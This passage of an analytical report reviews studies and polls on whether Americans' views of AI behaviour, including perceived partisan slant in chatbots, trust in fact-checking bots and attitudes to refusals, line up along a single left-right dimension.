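With 29,736 judgments, this test could detect a moderate effect across the whole sample but could not accurately estimate each person's position. Even if one dimension accounted for 14 percent of the variation in ratings, four ratings per person would recover only about 39 percent of the variation in people's positions on it. Testing for several weaker dimensions would require many more judgments per person.

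### Both parties see the same slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers head to head and judge their partisan slant rather than say whether they approved of them. The participants made 180,126 evaluations without seeing the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

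*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People judged Google's models the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's.

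People who disagree about politics can evidently agree on which direction an answer leans. In the formula q + wf, Democrats and Republicans have different values of w but give similar estimates of f. This supports the idea that Americans share a left-right scale and can apply it to AI answers. But the study's questions were specifically about partisan slant, so its results can't show whether people would have used that scale unprompted or whether other differences mattered more to them.

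When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant and said they would be more likely to use the models. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round, covering models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged unslanted. In PARETO, each side slightly preferred answers that argued for its own position.

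One reason for the difference may be how the studies identified slanted answers. Stray and colleagues told the model which side to argue for, while Westwood and colleagues relied on people's judgments of slant. Someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted, which would make unslanted answers look better than they are. The studies also asked people different questions, which may also matter because people can think a neutral answer is higher quality but enjoy reading one that agrees with them. In both studies, neutral or balanced answers did well with both sides.

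### Choosing a whole assistant

Outside these experiments, people usually pick an assistant and then take whatever answers it gives. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent …*, studied the choice between two chatbots that checked news headlines. Both used the same model, but the researchers gave each bot a political persona and limited most of its searches to outlets on its side. They showed participants examples of the outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't tell them that one bot was liberal and the other conservative.

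In the experiment that offered a choice, 293 Americans each picked one bot to check eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The division is clear, but ideology improves prediction less than these percentages suggest. About 36 percent of the participants were conservative. A guess that everyone would choose the left-leaning bot would be wrong for 64.2 percent of them. Guessing instead that conservatives would choose the other bot would raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points across the whole sample. In Marble and Tyler's surveys of the public, one dimension raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points. The moderates' choices also suggest that something besides ideology mattered, perhaps the outlets' reputations for accuracy.

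In a separate experiment, 412 people had to use both bots. Correct verdicts from either bot changed their trust in headlines. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.78 when it correctly called one false. A bot's politics made no clear difference for false headlines and only a slight one for true headlines, mainly when the headline was also far from the person's own politics.

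People tended to choose a bot that shared their politics, but learned from either one when they had to use it. One experiment measured which bot people chose, and the other measured how their trust in headlines changed. Because these are different measures, the experiments can't show that party lines disappear when people judge single answers and return when they choose a bundle of answers. People could trust a bot's verdict and still prefer not to use the bot.

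The choice experiment also can't separate the effect of bundling from the effect of labels. Participants chose before seeing any answers, so they were reacting to the lists of outlets. People in the other experiment saw the same lists, along with blue and red badges on the sources. Neither experiment had a version that hid the outlets' politics.

Bundling could divide people along party lines even without labels if an assistant leans the same way in every answer. Suppose someone with a slight liberal leaning prefers the liberal assistant's answer 55 percent of the time, independently on each question. Over 101 questions, they have an 84 percent chance of preferring that assistant's answers more often than the other's. A slant that barely affects single ratings could therefore strongly affect which assistant people keep using. To test this, researchers could let people try two assistants over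 many questions and hide the names and sources from a random half of them.

A model's reputation may also affect whether people choose it. Preliminary research by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found that Republicans on X tended to choose Grok over Perplexity, another AI system, for fact-checking. Yet when participants in PARETO didn't know which model had written an answer, the conservative side rated Grok's default answers no higher than GPT's and lower than Claude's. In the late-summer round of the slant study, people perceived Grok as the most left-leaning model. Republicans on X may have chosen Grok for its reputation as the alternative to "woke" AI. But these studies used different versions of Grok, and PARETO didn't test Perplexity, so the comparison is only suggestive.

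### What a political label changes

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) isolates the effect of a label by keeping the model the same. Its 2,144 American participants each held an economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the other party. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

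When people saw no message, ChatGPT reduced their agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When they saw the strongest message, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28 percent smaller. That message also made people argue more with ChatGPT and say they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A message about bias that didn't name a side had less effect on persuasion, so the partisan warnings did more than make people generally cautious.

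Labels can therefore change how people respond to the same model, although ChatGPT still had most of its original effect. The experiment doesn't show how much a label would divide the parties over which assistant to use. Democrats read that ChatGPT favored Republicans, and Republicans read that it favored Democrats, so the experiment didn't test whether people are attracted to a model said to favor their own party. In public life, both parties would hear the same claim, which might put off one and attract the other.

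If raters saw political labels on every comparison, the labels could act like constant party pressure in a legislature. Scaling the ratings would place the two sides further apart, and no one could tell from the ratings alone that the labels had caused the shift.

Developers can avoid this by hiding model names from raters, as PARETO did, but they can't hide the names from customers. Donald Trump has called AI "woke", and a party cue like that can reach people before they read any answers. A developer could therefore train a model whose answers both sides approve of in blind ratings and still find that one party's supporters prefer a competitor.

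## Opinion surveys on how AI should behave

Party labels can change how people respond to a model, but people's views on how AI should behave might line up from left to right even without labels. If they do, as the reply about ideology would predict, raters might judge even answers with no political content by that ordering. American surveys do find party gaps on AI, but the gaps are mostly modest on questions about what AI should do. They are about as large as the gaps between men and women or between young and old, and often appear on different questions from those gaps.

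### Four aims for AI in Germany and the United States

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey that asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four aims were to them when choosing an AI service. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave accuracy an average of 6.0, safety (preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content) 5.7, reducing bias 5.5, and portraying an aspirational view of society 4.6. Germans gave every aim a lower average.

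The table shows which factors predicted Americans' answers, with the others, including age and education, held constant. For ideology, AI use and support for free speech, which the survey measured on 7-point scales, the table compares people at opposite ends of the scale. An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Safety | Reducing bias | Aspirational portrayals |
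|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most conservative vs. most liberal | −0.30* | −0.24 | −0.66* | 0.12 |
| Democrats vs. everyone else | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.26* |
| Women and others vs. men | 0.18* | 0.69* | 0.53* | 0.22* |
| Most vs. least frequent AI use | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90* |
| Strongest vs. weakest support for free speech | 0.72* | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

No single factor dominates across all the aims. Support for free speech matters most for accuracy, gender for safety, and AI use for aspirational portrayals. Ideology has the largest coefficient for reducing bias, but that coefficient compares the two ends of the ideology scale, where few people sit. Two Americans two standard deviations apart in ideology would differ by about 0.41 on reducing bias, less than the gender gap of 0.53. All the factors together explain only 3 to 11 percent of the variation in Americans' answers.

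The German results fit the reply better. Germans further to the left and Green Party supporters gave slightly more importance to all four aims. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that ideology matters more in the United States for aspirational portrayals, but in their separate estimates, each step to the right lowered the rating of these portrayals by 0.13 in Germany and had no detectable effect in the United States. They also don't report how strongly people's ratings of the four aims correlate, which a test for a shared dimension would need.

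### What Americans would ban

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked more concrete questions. In April 2026, 1,082 American adults each saw 10 of 15 possible uses of publicly available AI tools and said whether those uses should be allowed. The table gives the percentage who said each use should not be allowed, followed by the gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Use | All adults | Democrats minus Republicans | Women minus men | Over 64 minus under 30 |
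|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on investments | 34% | 16 | 5 | −7 |
| Instructions for making weapons | 76% | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54% | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 76% | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| Definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 59% | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| Identifying private people in images | 77% | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Recommending how to vote | 73% | 3 | 8 | 22 |
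| Average of all 15 uses | 72% | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Only about 175 to 250 supporters of each party were asked each question, so chance could explain many of the gaps below about 10 points. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a ban on each of the 15 uses, and women were more likely than men to want one on 14 of them. For 13 of the 15 uses, the most common answer was still the same in both parties, so knowing someone's party would not change the best guess about their answer.

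These gaps allow a rough test for a single dimension. If one dimension explained all the answers, Democrats and Republicans would differ in their average position on it, and so would young and old people. Questions that depend heavily on that position (those with a large β in the formula for votes) would then show large gaps both between parties and between age groups. Across the 15 questions, however, the party gaps and age gaps correlate at −0.56, so questions with larger party gaps tend to have smaller age gaps. Party gaps and gaps between men and women correlate at 0.44.

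This suggests at least two kinds of disagreement, though 15 noisy gaps are too few to establish this. Part of the negative correlation comes from the question about investment advice, to which many older people answered that they didn't know. Without that question, the correlation is −0.42. Ceiling effects are unlikely to explain the negative correlation. When nearly everyone agrees on a question, both gaps must be small, which would make the two sets of gaps more alike.

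The question about voting comes closest to the issue of whether AI should be politically neutral, and another poll found a similar pattern. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 48 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older. The parties differed much less, with 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans not comfortable.

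Age also makes more difference than party to whether people have talked to an AI for companionship. In YouGov's survey, 24 percent of adults under 30 had done so, compared with 3 percent of those over 64. Among Democrats it was 12 percent, and among Republicans 15 percent. Party made more difference to how people felt about an AI therapist, which 55 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said would make them very uncomfortable. But the gap between women (56 percent) and men (43 percent) was slightly larger.

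### Why a party gap is not a dimension

The largest party gaps tend to be over what government should do about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This 24-point gap is not evidence that party organizes opinion on AI as a whole.

Suppose a population is split evenly between two parties and answers four yes-or-no questions about AI, each of which also splits people evenly. If the parties differ by 25 points on a question, party and answer correlate at 0.25. The table shows four ways the answers could be related. As before, a large first eigenvalue indicates a shared dimension.

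| Population | Party and question 1 | Party and each other question | Any two questions | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party matters on one question | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Party matters on all four, and nothing else links them | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.19, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 |
| A shared dimension that is related to party | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| A shared dimension unrelated to party | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

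A poll that asked only the first question would show the same 25-point gap in three of these populations, although only one of the three has a strong shared dimension. Even if every question had a 25-point gap, party alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.06 (0.25 × 0.25) between any two questions. A correlation of 0.50 would require a gap of about 71 points on each question.

In the last population, the parties don't differ, but people's answers still fall along one dimension. Some people might want AI to do less than others do, whatever their politics. Polls that report answers only by party, sex and age can't rule this out, because they don't show whether the people who would ban AI from giving legal advice are the same ones who would ban it from giving medical advice. YouGov's individual responses could show this, because each person was randomly assigned 10 of the 15 questions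 and about 460 people should have answered any given pair.

### Factor analyses of attitudes to AI

Factor analysis looks for shared dimensions, called factors, behind the correlations between questions. A question's loading is its correlation with a factor. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) applied factor analysis to nine statements about AI systems that refuse to answer. The six statements it kept had loadings of 0.60 to 0.84 and were mostly complaints, such as that refusals are frustrating or a sign of failure. The statement that a refusal is a sign of integrity had a loading of only 0.16, even after the researchers reversed its scale so that agreement counted against the complaints.

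Squaring a loading gives the share of variation that the factor explains, so the shared factor explains about 70 percent of the variation in whether people find refusals frustrating, but less than 3 percent of the variation in whether they see integrity in them. Someone can apparently be annoyed by a refusal and still respect it. The wording may partly explain this result, because people who tend to agree with any statement will agree with both praise and complaints, which weakens the expected negative correlation between them. This dimension also covers only refusals, so it doesn't show whether people who dislike them also want AI companions or political advice.

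Broader attitudes to AI don't reduce to one dimension either, according to a review of earlier research in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026). The review describes a widely used attitude scale by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, who found that people can hold positive and negative views of AI at the same time.

Flanders and Nungsari tested whether wider values predict opinion on AI, using provisional data from the World Values Survey. In the survey, 40,960 people in 24 national samples said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading ones in every sample. The researchers also sorted people into eleven groups by their values, without using their opinion of AI. Across the groups, the share with a favorable view ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent, so the groups could explain at most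 about 2 percent of the variation in whether people viewed AI favorably.

People who favored secular reasoning were more positive about AI in one group but seemed to be more negative in another. This gives little support to the idea that people's positions on AI follow from their existing worldview. But one general question can't show how opinions on separate AI behaviors are related, and the global results might hide a stronger pattern in the United States.

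### How party cues could connect the questions

American opinion on AI regulation has shifted in ways that fit party cues. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. A stable ideology about AI would be unlikely to reverse the gap in two years. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that time, and people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it.

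A gap has also opened between Democrats and Republicans on whether companies will develop AI responsibly. In 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence that they would, while two years earlier the parties hardly differed. Trust in the government in office can't explain this gap directly. Democrats may have come to associate AI companies with the Trump administration, but the survey didn't test that explanation.

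On regulation, the gap depends on the question. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters in March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Republicans were slightly more worried about limited regulation, by 48 to 42 percent. That difference could be chance, but the survey shows no sign of the large gap in the other direction that Annenberg found at about the same time. The question combines regulation with competition from China.

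According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican local officials were less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023. But most of the Republicans supported it by 2023, and the gap showed some signs of narrowing, so the parties did not have fixed, opposing positions for voters to learn.

A stronger cue came in July 2025, when Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, quotes its requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and reports that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right. Both parties' supporters mostly oppose voting recommendations by AI, and people on both sides of contested issues liked PARETO's balanced answers. Most people share the principle of neutrality, but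 it could start to divide them if Democrats came to see "neutral AI" as a Republican slogan. Reducing bias may become a party issue even more easily, since it already had the clearest link to ideology among Americans in 2024, before the order.

One such cue would not create a general dimension. In the second population in the table, the parties differ by 25 points on all four questions, and the answers are almost unrelated. If leaders took opposite sides on one question and widened its gap to 60 points, its correlation with each of the others would rise only to 0.15. If they did this on all four, any two questions would correlate at 0.36, and the first eigenvalue would rise from 1.19 to 2.08. This would happen whichever side each party took on each question, as long as supporters followed. A left-right dimension on AI could therefore form around positions with no logical connection to each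 other.

There was little sign of such a package shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), an early October survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that Democrats had a small advantage on whom people trusted to handle AI, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party. Opinion of AI was also still changing quickly. The share of people who viewed it unfavorably fell from 51 to 45 percent in a month. People who don't know which party to trust on AI have probably not learned which AI positions belong to which party.

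In the experiment described earlier, people read that ChatGPT favored the other party, which linked a party to a model. To test whether cues can organize opinion, researchers would need to tell people which positions each party holds. They could tell a random half of participants where party leaders stand on refusals, companionship, medical advice and political neutrality, then ask all participants for their views on the four issues. Wider party gaps in the informed half than in the other half would show that people followed the cues, and higher correlations between the four answers would show that a shared dimension had begun to form.

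### From opinions about rules to ratings of answers

None of these polls links people's opinions about AI rules to their ratings of particular answers, so there is no direct estimate of how well one predicts the other. Several findings suggest the link could be weak.

When Americans rate both accuracy and safety as very important, their ratings don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted. For example, a rater may have to compare a complete answer about a dangerous chemical with a cautious refusal, and someone who gave both aims a 7 in the survey could reasonably prefer either.

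People also mean different things by the same words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied the instructions for an ideal AI that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values each drew requests from fewer than a quarter of participants. But some who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Two people who both ask for truthfulness could therefore disagree about which of two answers is more truthful. Many participants also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a single comparison of two answers may not capture.

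People's use of AI also fits poorly with the rules they support. In YouGov's survey, 30 percent had asked AI for health advice and another 22 percent would consider it. Yet 54 percent said AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if they don't give a definitive diagnosis. Some people who have asked AI for health advice or would consider it probably also oppose allowing it, unless they misread the question. Gottfried and colleagues found that younger adults use chatbots more than older ones, but that adults under 30 are more likely than others to expect AI to harm society. This compares age groups, so the young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who expect harm.

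Party would predict ratings even less well than opinions about AI rules do. Suppose party correlates at 0.25 with an opinion about AI rules, that opinion correlates at 0.4 with a rating, and party affects the rating in no other way. Party and the rating then correlate at 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If raters split evenly on a comparison, someone who knew a rater's party could predict that rater's choice correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Ratings of answers about abortion or immigration are an exception, because party can also affect them through people's views on the issue itself.

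Researchers could use existing data to test the middle step, whether opinions about rules predict ratings, because PRISM contains both people's instructions and their ratings of answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some participants wanted strict guardrails and others rejected them. If opinions do predict ratings, people who asked for guardrails should rate refusals and cautious answers to similar prompts higher than people who rejected them. The test would probably understate the link, because two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an instruction expressed. It also couldn't show whether the disagreement follows party lines, since PRISM didn't ask participants about their politics.
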